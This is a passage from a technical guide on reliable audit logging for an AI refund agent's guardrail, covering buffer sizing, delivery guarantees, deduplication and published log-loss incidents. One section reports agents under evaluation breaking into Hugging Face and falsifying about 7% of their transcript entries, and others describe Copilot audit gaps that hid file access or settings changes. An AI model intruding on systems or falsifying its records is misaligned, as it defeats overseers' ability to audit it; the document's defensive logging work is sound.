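| Open Policy Agent, decision log | No limit | 300–600 seconds | Not applicable; memory use grows |
| Open Policy Agent, fixed-count buffer | 10,000 decisions | 300–600 seconds | Drops the oldest |
| Open Policy Agent, tracing | 2,048 spans | 5 seconds | Drops spans, unless set to wait |

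Suppose the collector is down for ten minutes while the refund agent runs at its peak of 50 decisions a second, all in one process. If *r* is the rate, *T* the length of the outage and *Q* the size of an initially empty queue, the number of records lost is

max(0, *rT* − *Q*).

The 2,048-entry queue fills in about 41 seconds. Of the 30,000 records generated during the outage, 27,952 (93%) are lost. The remaining 2,048 come from the start of the outage if the library drops new entries, or from the end if it drops old ones.

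OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* suggests queues of 4,096 to 8,192 entries for production. The table below compares larger buffers, assuming each record, including its conversation, takes up 8 kilobytes.

| Buffer | Space needed | Time until full | Lost in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 records in memory | 16 MB | 41 seconds | 27,952 (93%) |
| 8,192 records in memory | 66 MB | 2 minutes 44 seconds | 21,808 (73%) |
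| 30,000 records in memory | 240 MB | 10 minutes | 0 |
| 1,250,000 records on disk | 10 GB | 6 hours 57 minutes | 0 |

The figures for memory queues are a best case. The library removes each batch from the queue before sending it and loses the batch if the last retry fails. An exporter that fails quickly can therefore keep emptying the queue and discarding its contents throughout the outage, however large the queue is. The time limit on exports is not always dependable either. According to OpenTelemetry's Python documentation, the setting for log records currently has no effect.

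A larger memory queue also puts more records at risk in a crash. If the process with the 30,000-entry queue crashes nine minutes into the outage, it loses 27,000 records.

A disk buffer survives such a crash. The OpenTelemetry Collector can keep its queue on disk, which protects records it has already received, but new records can't reach that disk while the collector is down. To buffer new records during an outage, the retailer could run a small collector with a disk queue on each guardrail server and have it forward records to the central one. It would also need to raise the five-minute retry limit, which also applies to disk queues, and might need to raise the limit of 1,000 batches. Records can still be lost if the disk fails or runs out of space.

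An oversight log also needs protection between the guardrail and the local collector, because the collector may stop after the guardrail has already approved a refund. For ordinary telemetry, OpenTelemetry reasonably considers this protection often less critical, since local connections are reliable and extra queues can harm the application.

Some software makes the caller wait instead of dropping records. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes an extended version of Open Policy Agent that can buffer decisions on disk, but by default uses a memory buffer of about 500 megabytes. When the buffer is full, the software slows the programs that send it requests. At 8 kilobytes a record, the buffer would last the refund agent about 22 minutes at the peak rate, after which customers would start to notice the slowdown. A crash would still destroy any records in memory.

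### How PayPal's gateway lost usage records

PayPal has described these problems in the gateway between its software and language models from several providers (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, October 2026). The gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and handles millions of requests a day. A control service checks each request against access and spending policies. The requests and responses themselves pass through Envoy, an open-source proxy.

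The control service originally sent a usage event for each request through a queue in its own memory. Sasidharan and colleagues found four ways in which it silently lost events:

- The queue was full.
- Retries ran out.
- The pod, the unit in which the service runs, shut down.
- The client disconnected before the response's trailers arrived.

Trailers are fields that follow the body of a response, and here they contained the token counts. The last of these losses occurred before there was a complete event to store, so a larger queue or a disk buffer would not have prevented it. A customer who closes a chat window halfway through an answer could cause the same loss in any log written only after the response ends.

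PayPal moved the durable record to Envoy's access log. Envoy writes an entry for every stream, including streams that are interrupted, requests that the gateway rejects, and requests that arrive while the control service is down. The control service adds the caller, the model and the cost from data it already has in memory, so it doesn't need an extra network call or disk write. Each entry is a line of text on Envoy's standard output, which the container software saves on the machine's disk. Another program on the machine sends the lines to a log service, and from there they go to PayPal's data warehouse. During the migration, PayPal ran the old and new systems side by side to compare their records.

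Once a line is on disk, it survives a crash of the gateway process. But a hard crash of Envoy can still lose one flush interval of entries, which PayPal puts at a few seconds, and the failure of a whole machine can lose several seconds of lines that have not yet left it. With a five-second interval, the refund agent could lose 250 entries at its peak. Sasidharan and colleagues call the remaining loss small and bounded, whereas the old queue's loss was unlimited. They don't report how many events either design lost, so their report is good evidence of how such losses happen but not of how often.

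The new design also lost data, because Envoy silently discards metadata from an external service unless its configuration lists the permitted categories. Without this allow list, every request still had a row in the table, but every column that depended on the metadata was empty. Only an end-to-end test with a real copy of Envoy exposed the error. Comparing the number of requests with the number of rows would have missed it, so builders also need to check that required fields have values.

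PayPal also had to protect the step that removes duplicates. The warehouse keeps one row per request identifier. If clients could choose that identifier, someone could reuse an old one and make a new request disappear from the final table. Envoy therefore generates the identifiers itself and ignores any that clients supply.

PayPal deliberately lets observability fail open. If the metrics service stops, requests continue, because "a telemetry outage must never become a traffic outage". Access control and data protection fail closed, since a rule that stops working during an outage offers no protection. This division is reasonable for usage data, because a lost record might mean an error in a department's bill, while stopping traffic would interrupt thousands of people. The trade-off is different when the record is the only proof that a refund was authorized.

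PayPal's usage records show who called which model, the number of tokens, the cost and whether the request succeeded, and they include rejected requests. They omit the prompt and the result of each policy rule, so they don't fully explain guardrail decisions. PayPal keeps specific reasons for denying access to a model in other logs and logs data-protection events separately. A retailer could use the same route for its decision records, but it would have to add the policy version, rule results and human approvals, and test that those fields reach the final table.

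## What past losses of logs show

In its account, PayPal does not say whether anyone later needed the lost records. For six other incidents, operators, official reviewers or outside researchers have published more about how much was lost, how people noticed or what they couldn't find out as a result. Three of these incidents involve ordinary cloud services and three involve AI systems.

### Two failures in log delivery

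Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, records each request and sends the records to customers who want them for compliance, accounting or troubleshooting. For roughly 3.5 hours on 14 November 2024, it lost about 55% of the records it would normally have sent, according to its postmortem (Cloudflare, 2024). It sends about 4.5 trillion records on a typical day, so the loss was around 360 billion if traffic was spread evenly over the day.

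The incident began when engineers added a new type of log and a bug produced a blank list of the customers whose records should be forwarded. The team noticed and reversed the change in under five minutes. But when the forwarding program had no list, it forwarded every customer's records so that none would be lost. Cloudflare had added this failsafe when it had far less traffic. The next system kept a separate buffer for each customer, and it now had to manage about 40 million buffers instead of 1 million. It had safeguards against such an overload, but nobody had configured them. The system stopped responding, and Cloudflare needed several hours to reset it and recover.

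Cloudflare acknowledged that it hadn't regularly tested whether the wider system could handle the failsafe. A backup route for the refund agent's records could fail in the same way if the retailer never tests it at full load.

Cloudflare's status notices on the day of the incident described "delays", according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2024), so a customer could reasonably have waited for records that no longer existed. Cloudflare reported the records lost in its postmortem twelve days later. The postmortem's 55% figure is relative to normal log volume and doesn't identify which requests are missing. A customer with no record of a particular visitor during those hours therefore can't conclude that the visitor stayed away.

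Microsoft's loss of security logs in 2024 lasted much longer. A fix to its log collection service triggered a bug in its monitoring agents, the programs that upload log data from its servers. Some agents began malfunctioning at 23:00 UTC on 2 September. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and introduced a partial workaround two weeks later, periodically restarting the agents or servers. CISO2CISO reported that the problem continued until 3 October for some services. The affected records included sign-ins to Entra, which manages users' identities, and alerts from Sentinel, a security monitoring product.

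Microsoft publicly described the data as "partially incomplete" without giving a percentage. It later completed a final review, but cloudscout.one's *Partially incomplete log data due to monitoring agent issue* (2024) indicates that only administrators with certain roles could open the message about it.

Some records survived because the agents kept saving them in a local cache while uploads were failing. But once a cache was full, new records overwrote the oldest ones, which Microsoft could not recover. The 10-gigabyte disk buffer considered earlier for the refund agent would have the same weakness. At the average rate, it fills in 30 hours. If uploads failed for three days before anyone noticed, the retailer would lose the first 42 hours of records, or 1,750,000 decisions. A buffer has to last until engineers have noticed and repaired a fault. To cover the 17 days between the start of Microsoft's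 fault and its workaround, the refund agent would need 136 gigabytes, which is still cheap.

Customers had little reason to suspect a problem. Microsoft said in a notice, quoted by Business Insider, that the fault had affected only log collection and not the uptime of any service. It also said the issue was unrelated to any security compromise. An intruder could still have signed in during those weeks, and a customer whose sign-in records are missing may be unable to find out. A Microsoft vice president told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had rolled back a service change and informed all affected customers.

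### Logs that had expired or cost extra

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read e-mail belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. It had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let it forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually informative because an official body, rather than the operator, examined the evidence. Logs were missing because Microsoft had never collected some of them for most victims and had not kept others long enough, not because of a crash or a full queue.

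The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert based on a log of access to individual mailbox items. It had this log because it paid for a premium licence, which few if any other victims had. Detection also depended on State's analysts, who had spent three years learning to recognise unusual mailbox access. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail.

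Microsoft then turned on the detailed log for other victims, but it could not supply entries for the weeks of the attack. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had accessed its data on 21 June, but later provided audit logs showing that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft shared only part of the relevant data, so the department could not fully assess the damage. British investigators had trouble checking Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims lacked the detailed log too.

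The US cybersecurity agency CISA recreated much of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided generating entries in the mailbox log. Whether a victim had this evidence therefore depended on its licence. A retailer that buys its guardrail from a vendor could face the same problem if detailed decision records cost extra. If it upgraded after a disputed refund, it would have records only of later refunds.

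Retention rules also left the date of the first access uncertain. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have happened earlier, because the standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. That date is 31 days before State first noticed anything, so it may mark the start of the surviving logs rather than the start of the attack. Microsoft had some support for its date, because the earliest server it had linked to the attack was only days older.

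The other unanswered question is how the group obtained the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) called a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails, the most probable source. The company said that because of its retention policies it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. It later realised it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and corrected the post in March 2024, six months after publishing it. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had taken the key.

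Longer retention might not have shown how the key was stolen, since the thieves could have used a route that Microsoft never logged. The Board still recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It suggested ten years or more for some valuable logs. The stolen key dated from 2016, so this rule would have required about seven years of logs by the time of the attack, far more than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum.

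The refund agent's policy file raises a similar problem. An edit made in 2024 can still affect refunds in 2026, so the retailer should keep the record of who made the edit for as long as that version is in force, plus the period in which customers can dispute a refund. If the retailer deletes all its records at the same age, it will lose the explanation for its oldest rules while the guardrail still applies them.

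The Board also recommended that cloud providers give customers logs of all access to their business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months by default. By then Microsoft had already promised wider free access to logs (Foley, 2023, *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack*). Help Net Security reported that Microsoft also raised its default retention period from 90 to 180 days.

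### Missing entries in AI audit logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read and summarise an organisation's files, and the audit log should identify each file it uses. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on these log entries when he noticed that some were wrong. He then discovered that a user could deliberately make the log omit a file that Copilot had used, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

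Korman calls the resulting log empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says more precisely that there was an audit event, but it did not name the file. Counting events would therefore have missed the problem, just as counting rows would have missed PayPal's empty columns.

Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August 2025. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and reported the problem a year earlier. On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the issue, and heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* reported that the company had not informed its customers. It is unclear when the problem began, and nobody has published an estimate of how many log entries it affected. An organisation investigating a leak from the affected period may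 see that an employee used Copilot but not which file Copilot read, and may not know that the entry is incomplete.

Researchers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found a related gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. They had noticed missing entries during other work and decided to test the log systematically. They created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of recorded actions. As Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports, four kinds of action were missing from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025:

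- changing how an agent authenticates its users
- changing the settings of its conversation log
- sharing the agent
- publishing a new version

The second of these matters most for an audit, because someone could have switched off an agent's conversation log without leaving a record of the change. Sign-in records can still help investigators find out who was using Copilot Studio at the time, but they don't show what each person changed.

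Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four actions produced log entries. In November, entries for two of the actions were missing again. They still weren't appearing consistently when Datadog published its findings in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the fault. One successful test therefore shows only that logging worked on that day. Datadog had also reported a fifth action, but Microsoft replied that logging for that action was working as intended and changed its documentation.

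Other gaps are deliberate. Microsoft designed its 365 audit log to record metadata about Copilot use but not the prompts or answers, for privacy and security reasons, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Investigators have to retrieve the text with a separate tool. The design recommended earlier for the refund agent similarly separates the log from the content store. An organisation that assumes the audit log contains everything may learn too late that it had to preserve the text separately.

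### Records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes what three outside researchers could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main communication channel and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far more evidence than the e-mail hackers' victims had.

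OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the channel and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The new data led to substantial revisions of the report. An auditor who receives a selection of records should therefore ask how the operator chose them.

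Even in the larger set, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had erased it, and an unknown number ended early. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Some messages had also gone through channels that the main dataset did not cover.

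To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the channel and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty. If they had found the actions behind 91 of the messages, for example, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%. The method also can't detect actions that left no message, so the estimate covers only the agents' activity on the channel.

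At least 96 surviving transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious changes but could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. There was too much text for the three investigators to read, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. One of these agents initially missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

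### How people discovered the losses

| Incident and type of loss | Duration | Share missing | How people noticed | What they could recover | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2024: accident | About 3.5 hours | About 55% | Engineers saw the faulty configuration within minutes | Nothing reported | Did a particular request arrive? |
| Microsoft security logs, 2024: accident | 17 days to a partial workaround; a month for some services | Not published | Microsoft detected it after about three days | Records still in local caches | Did an intruder sign in? |
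| Microsoft e-mail, 2023: product tier and retention rule | The whole attack, for victims without the premium log | All detailed mailbox entries for those victims | Investigators needed the logs | Parts of other logs | What did the intruders read, and how did they get the key? |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025: software defect | Until August 2025; start unclear | Unknown | An outsider noticed by chance | Nothing reported | Which file did Copilot use? |
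| Copilot Studio, 2025–26: software defect | At least four weeks; two gaps returned | Four kinds of action | Outsiders compared actions with entries | Who had used the tool | Who changed an agent's settings? |
| Hugging Face, 2026: resets and incomplete collection | About a week of activity | Just under 10% on the main channel | Investigators matched messages to transcripts | Most transcripts, after further requests | Were there subtler falsifications? |

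The open questions about Cloudflare's loss and Microsoft's 2024 loss are examples of what a customer might ask, because neither company has described a specific investigation that failed. The e-mail intrusion is stronger evidence of harm because the Board documented how missing logs hindered actual investigations.

The operator was the first to notice both delivery failures. Such failures often cause errors or a sudden change in volume, which engineers already monitor. During the two Copilot defects, however, the services worked normally and the logs kept receiving other entries. Outsiders found these gaps by performing an action and then looking for its record.

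Operators can read contracts and settings before an incident to find losses caused by retention rules, product tiers and deliberate design. A larger buffer wouldn't prevent any of these losses. The retailer could ask its guardrail vendor which outcomes the standard product records, how long it keeps them and which fields it leaves out. Losses from accidents and defects are harder to find this way, because documentation describes how logging should work. For example, Microsoft's documentation listed the four Copilot Studio actions as logged when they were not.

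### Losses that nobody noticed

Published incidents give a distorted picture of how logs fail, because companies can't write postmortems about losses they haven't noticed. Suppose that in a year a group of companies has 10 large losses, such as interrupted delivery, and 100 small ones, such as a single missing field. They notice 9 of the large losses but only 5 of the small ones. If they publish everything they notice, 64% of the postmortems will describe large losses, although 91% of the losses were small. A reader would conclude that interrupted delivery is the main danger and might not think to look for missing fields.

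Companies also decide what to publish. The Copilot defect became public because Korman wrote about it, and Microsoft took months to correct its crash dump explanation, doing so in response to the Board's questions. Four of the six incidents involve Microsoft, but this doesn't show that its logs are less reliable than its competitors'. Its products are widely used, and outside researchers and a government board have examined them closely. A vendor with no published incidents may have better logs, or may never have checked for missing records.

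## Choosing a delivery guarantee

When the guardrail sends a decision record and gets no acknowledgement, its software can drop the record or send it again. Some of the losses described earlier happened because software dropped records by default, after a few retries or none. Sending the record again can create a duplicate, because the first copy may have arrived.

### What the sender does without an acknowledgement

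| Guarantee | If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most once | Gives up | The record may be missing, but there is never a second copy |
| At least once | Sends the record again until an acknowledgement arrives | The record arrives, perhaps several times |
| Exactly once | Sends it again in a form that lets the receiver recognise a repeat | The record takes effect once |

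"Exactly once" means that each record appears in the log once, though the network may carry it several times. The simplest at-most-once method is fire-and-forget, in which the sender neither waits for an acknowledgement nor resends. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* points out that a sender that waits for an acknowledgement but never resends also offers only at-most-once delivery. Waiting lets an engineer discover that a record was lost but doesn't recover it.

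At-least-once delivery depends on two conditions. The sender must keep the record until the acknowledgement arrives, and the connection must eventually recover.

### The two generals

If the guardrail receives no acknowledgement from the log store, it can't determine what went wrong. The record may have been lost on the way, the store may have crashed before saving it, or the store may have saved it but the acknowledgement was lost.

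More messages can't eliminate this uncertainty. In a problem that *Common knowledge revisited* credits to Gray (1978), two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes attacking at 11 o'clock. B agrees, but B's messenger may not get through, so B wants a confirmation before attacking. A sends one, but can't be sure it arrived.

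No number of confirmations is enough. If some exchange of messages always worked, there would be a shortest one. The general who sends its last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. If the enemy captures that messenger, the sender still attacks, so the other general must attack too, without having received the message. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, so it wasn't the shortest. This contradiction is avoided only if the exchange has no messages, but the problem rules out an attack without communication.

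Halpern and Moses proved a more general result in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990). The generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge, meaning each knows about it, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. According to the version of their theorem in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, a message's arrival can never become common knowledge if delivery isn't guaranteed.

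Reliable logging is easier than the generals' problem because the guardrail and the log store don't have to act at the same moment. Sending a record that the store already has does no harm, and one acknowledgement is enough to show that the record arrived. After the generals' problem, which is impossible to solve, Dahlin's lecture notes for a university systems course turn to at-least-once delivery, which a simple exchange of requests and acknowledgements can achieve.

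### Why a reliable middle stage is not enough

Making every stage between the guardrail and the index reliable is not enough to avoid the problem. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explained why in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, using the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can lose or damage data, but a disk can also return the wrong contents, software can miscopy a block, memory can fail, and either computer can crash partway through. A perfect network removes only the first of these threats, so the program still has to read the finished copy back from the far disk, compare its checksum with the original's, and start again if they differ. Once the program does this, a better network only reduces the number of retries.

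They also described a real case at M.I.T., where a network checked data on every hop between gateways, the computers that connected its parts. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But the checks didn't cover data while it was inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them with old listings by hand.

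The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of each message to the receiving computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the program on that computer had acted on the message. For the refund agent, a reply from the collector shows only that the collector has the record. The index may still reject the record because the amount reads "620 dollars". The guardrail needs a reply from the log store, sent after the record is stored where an auditor can find it.

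Saltzer and colleagues allow one alternative, in which the receiving computer accepts a message and also takes responsibility for making sure the target program acts on it. The sender may still need an end-to-end reply if that program can fail or reject the message. A builder could extend the idea to a durable queue in front of the log store. The queue could acknowledge the record and let the guardrail delete its own copy, provided the queue keeps the record until the log store confirms it. The queue should also set rejected records aside and alert an engineer.

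More reliable stages still reduce the number of records that have to be resent from the start. If five stages each lose 1% of records independently, about 4.9% of records, or 49,000 a day, have to be resent. If each stage loses 0.01%, the number falls to about 500 a day.

### Turning repeated deliveries into one record

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but adding 620 dollars to a daily total isn't. The retailer can combine at-least-once delivery with an idempotent insert:

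1. The guardrail creates the record identifier once, when it makes the decision, and puts it in the record along with the operation identifier.
2. It saves the complete record in a buffer on its own disk. (Whether the refund may go out before this step finishes is a separate choice.)
3. A background task sends the record. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, it sends the same record again, with longer and slightly random pauses so that all the servers don't retry at once.
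4. The log store inserts the record only if its identifier is new, and sends an acknowledgement once the insert is complete. For a repeat, it sends the same acknowledgement without inserting anything.
5. The guardrail deletes its local copy after the acknowledgement arrives.

The database should enforce step 4 with a unique index, a rule that no two rows may have the same identifier. A program that first searches for the identifier and then inserts the record can store a duplicate, because two copies that arrive together may both pass the search. The store should not return an error for a repeat, because the guardrail would then keep sending the record forever.

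| Failure | What happens next | Copies in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The network loses the record | The guardrail sends it again | 1 |
| The store crashes before the insert is complete | The guardrail sends it again | 1 |
| The network loses the acknowledgement | The guardrail sends it again; the store recognises the identifier | 1 |
| The guardrail crashes before deleting its copy | It sends the record again after restarting | 1 |
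| The guardrail's disk fails before delivery | No copy remains to send | 0 |

The last row shows the main gap in this design. The retailer can narrow it by delivering records quickly or by writing the buffer to two disks.

### What retries can and can't repair

Suppose each attempt to deliver a record fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. After *k* attempts for each of *N* records, the expected number lost is

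*N* × *p*ᵏ.

With 1,000,000 records and a 1% failure rate, one attempt loses 10,000 records a day, two lose 100, and three lose about one.

Independence is the weak assumption here. Suppose the network works perfectly except for one outage of 14.4 minutes, which is 1% of a day. If traffic is steady, a first attempt still has a 1% chance of failing. But if the guardrail makes all three attempts within three seconds, a record that fails once will almost certainly fail again. The probability of losing it is

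P(1st fails) × P(2nd fails | 1st failed) × P(3rd fails | both failed),

or about 0.01 × 1 × 1. Only records from the last three seconds of the outage get through on a later attempt, so the log loses about 9,965 records instead of one. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a vendor's figure for average packet loss says little about how many records three retries will save.

More attempts help only if they continue after the outage ends. Apache Kafka is a widely used message system whose sending library, by default, retries an undeliverable message for two minutes and then gives up, as shown on the programming tutorial site Baeldung. In the 14.4-minute outage, that setting would lose about 8,600 records, those from the first 12.4 minutes. A disk buffer with no time limit would lose none and need only 80 megabytes.

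The log store also needs spare capacity to catch up. After ten minutes at the peak rate, the backlog is 30,000 records. If the store can take 100 records a second while 50 new ones are still arriving, clearing the backlog takes another ten minutes. If it can take only 50, the backlog won't shrink until traffic falls.

Lost acknowledgements can create duplicate records. If every record arrives but the network loses 1% of the acknowledgements, the guardrail sends about 10,000 records a second time. Without deduplication, the log contains about 1,010,000 rows, and some refunds appear to have two approvals. If the 14.4-minute outage happens on the same day, the duplicates almost offset the missing records, so the log has close to 1,000,000 rows and checking only the total will miss both errors.

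### Kafka's exactly-once promise

Apache Kafka divides each topic, a named stream of messages, into partitions and copies each partition to several servers called brokers. Kafka's design documentation says that some systems' claims of exactly-once delivery are misleading because they don't cover failures of the sending or receiving program. Kafka's exactly-once guarantee also has limits, and it consists of two separate features.

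The idempotent producer removes duplicates between the sending library and the broker. *KIP-98*, the design proposal for both features, describes a broker that crashes after storing a message but before acknowledging it. The library sends the message again, and without protection the partition gets a second copy. Kafka therefore gives each sender a producer identifier, and the sender numbers its messages in each partition. If the broker has stored message 9,127 and receives 9,127 again, it rejects the repeat. If it receives 9,129 instead, message 9,128 is missing, and the broker returns an error that stops the sender.

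This feature has been on by default since version 3.0, according to Apache Kafka's *KafkaProducer*, but it works only within one session. If the guardrail crashes just after Kafka stores a record, it restarts with the record still in its disk buffer and sends it again. The restarted sender has a new producer identifier, so Kafka stores a second copy. The same happens if the guardrail's own code resends a record that the library has already accepted. Saltzer and colleagues described the general problem in 1984. An application's own retries look like new messages to the network, so only the application can recognise them, which is why the record identifier is still necessary.

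Transactions let a program write several messages so that readers get all of them or none. The program can include its reading position in the same transaction, because Kafka stores that position as a message. If a program reads decisions from one topic and writes summaries to another, Kafka commits both the summary and the new reading position or neither, even if the program crashes. A stable transactional identifier extends this guarantee across restarts, though Gustafson and colleagues set Kafka to discard an inactive identifier after seven days by default. Readers must also use the "read committed" setting. With the default setting, a program that copies records to the log store would include records from transactions that Kafka later cancelled.

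Kafka's delivery guarantee doesn't cover data once it leaves Kafka. Suppose a program reads record 9,127, inserts it into the log store and then saves its position in Kafka. If it crashes after the insert but before saving its position, it will insert the record again when it restarts. If it saves its position first and crashes before the insert, the record never reaches the log store. The Apache Kafka project recommends storing the position in the same place as the output, so that one database transaction saves both. The retailer can also rely on its unique index to prevent a second insert from creating a duplicate.

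A customer can still receive two refunds even when the log has exactly one record of the decision. To prevent this, the payment system needs its own check for repeated operation identifiers.

Software that implements a delivery guarantee can also have bugs. Apache Kafka's *Release Notes* for version 4.1.1 list one in Kafka Streams, a library for processing messages. Its at-least-once mode silently dropped messages when the sender failed on a message that was too large. Records that contain whole conversations would be the most likely to trigger such a bug.

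### The transactional outbox

The guardrail's database and the log can also become inconsistent. When the guardrail approves the 620-dollar refund, it adds 620 dollars to the budget total in its database and sends a decision record to the log. If it crashes between the two steps, the budget may change with no record, or the log may contain a record of an approval that the database then cancelled. AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern* calls this the dual-write problem.

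The transactional outbox solves this problem by putting both writes in one database transaction. The guardrail inserts the decision record into an outbox table in the same transaction as the budget change, so the database keeps both or neither. A separate program, the relay, reads the table and sends each record onwards. The outbox can also serve as the durable buffer in the design above.

If the relay crashes after sending a record but before noting that it did so, it will send the record again. An outbox therefore provides at-least-once delivery and still needs an idempotent insert at the receiving end. The outbox also depends on developers using it. Richardson warns in *Pattern* that a developer may forget to publish a message after updating the database. In the refund agent, for example, a new emergency override could change the budget without writing a record.

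A badly designed relay can lose records. Decodable's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* (2024) explains how this happens when the relay polls the table, checking for new rows at intervals. Two transactions run at once and receive row numbers 41 and 42, but 42 finishes first. The relay sends row 42 and marks everything up to 42 as read, so it skips row 41 when that row appears a moment later. This is most likely when traffic is heavy, because more transactions overlap. Decodable prefers to read the database's internal transaction log, which lists changes in the order they became final.

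AWS's sample relay avoids the skipped row because it reads all the remaining rows each time and deletes the ones it has sent. But after sending a batch to Amazon's queue service, it deletes every row in the batch without checking the reply for individual failures. The service can accept part of a batch and reject the rest, so the relay could delete a record that it never delivered. Anyone who copies this code should change it to delete only the rows that the reply lists as successful.

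### Mistakes with identifiers and acknowledgements

A common programming error is to create the identifier inside the retry loop, so that each attempt gets a new one. The log store then treats every copy as a separate decision, and all 10,000 duplicates in the example stay in the log. The code should create the identifier before the loop and save it with the record.

If two different records share an identifier, the effect is worse, because the store discards the second as a repeat. A guardrail that numbers its records from 1 after every restart would reuse its earlier identifiers. Short random identifiers can also collide. With 32 bits, a million records a day would produce about 116 colliding pairs in one day. At that rate, the 122 random bits of a standard random UUID keep the chance of any collision in five years below one in a quintillion. The component that writes the record should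 generate the identifier, as PayPal's gateway does, so that a client can't reuse an old one to hide a request. The store should also compare the contents when an identifier repeats, and raise an alarm if they differ.

The operation identifier alone can't be used to detect duplicates, because all the records about one refund share it. A store that kept only the first record with each identifier would lose the approval of the 620-dollar refund. AWS's second code sample, which sends database changes to the queue, has a similar error. It detects duplicates by the flight's identifier, so the queue could treat two changes to one flight as a repeated message.

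Many systems keep identifiers only for a limited time. If the log store deletes them after an hour and an outage lasts three, the guardrail will resend records whose acknowledgements were lost at the start, and the store will accept them as new. No short period is entirely safe because of the two generals problem, which means the store can't confirm that the guardrail received its last acknowledgement and stopped retrying. An oversight log keeps its records for months or years anyway, so a unique index over all of them can detect a repeat for as long as the original exists. If the retailer splits its table by day, it should use the time of the decision, which never changes. If it used the arrival time, a copy received after midnight would go into a different part of the table, where a separate index might not detect it.

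Decodable suggests storing only the highest position received from the source's transaction log and discarding any record at or below that position. This saves space but is risky for an oversight log. If record 43 arrives before record 42, the store will discard 42 as a duplicate even though 42 was never stored.

The last mistake is to acknowledge a record before enough copies exist. In Kafka, a sender can continue without a reply, wait for a reply from the partition's lead broker, or wait for confirmation that all "in-sync" brokers have the record. The guardrail deletes its local copy when it receives the reply, so if only the lead broker has the record at that point, a failure of that machine destroys the record. If the other brokers are 200 milliseconds behind, about ten decisions are at risk at the peak rate.

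Even the strictest setting, "all", can mean confirmation from only one broker, because Kafka removes slow or failed brokers from the in-sync group. Apache Kafka recommends at least three copies and a minimum of two in-sync brokers for topics that use transactions, and the same settings suit decision records. If two of the three brokers are down, Kafka then refuses new records, which wait in the guardrail's buffer. Apache Kafka puts the wait for full confirmation at around 10 milliseconds, which a background task can easily absorb. A power failure that stops all the brokers may still destroy a record, because its copies may not have reached a disk.

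### Which records need the stronger guarantee

The retailer should use at-least-once delivery with deduplication for decision records, human approvals and payment results. Resending 10,000 records of 8 kilobytes adds only 80 megabytes to the 8 gigabytes the system sends each day. Kafka's transactions are optional for these records because a unique identifier already makes duplicates harmless.

At-most-once delivery is enough when a later message replaces a lost one, or when people use only averages and a failure won't remove the data they need. It is usually enough for processor load, queue length and response times, and for most debugging traces. If a queue length reading is lost, another arrives within seconds.

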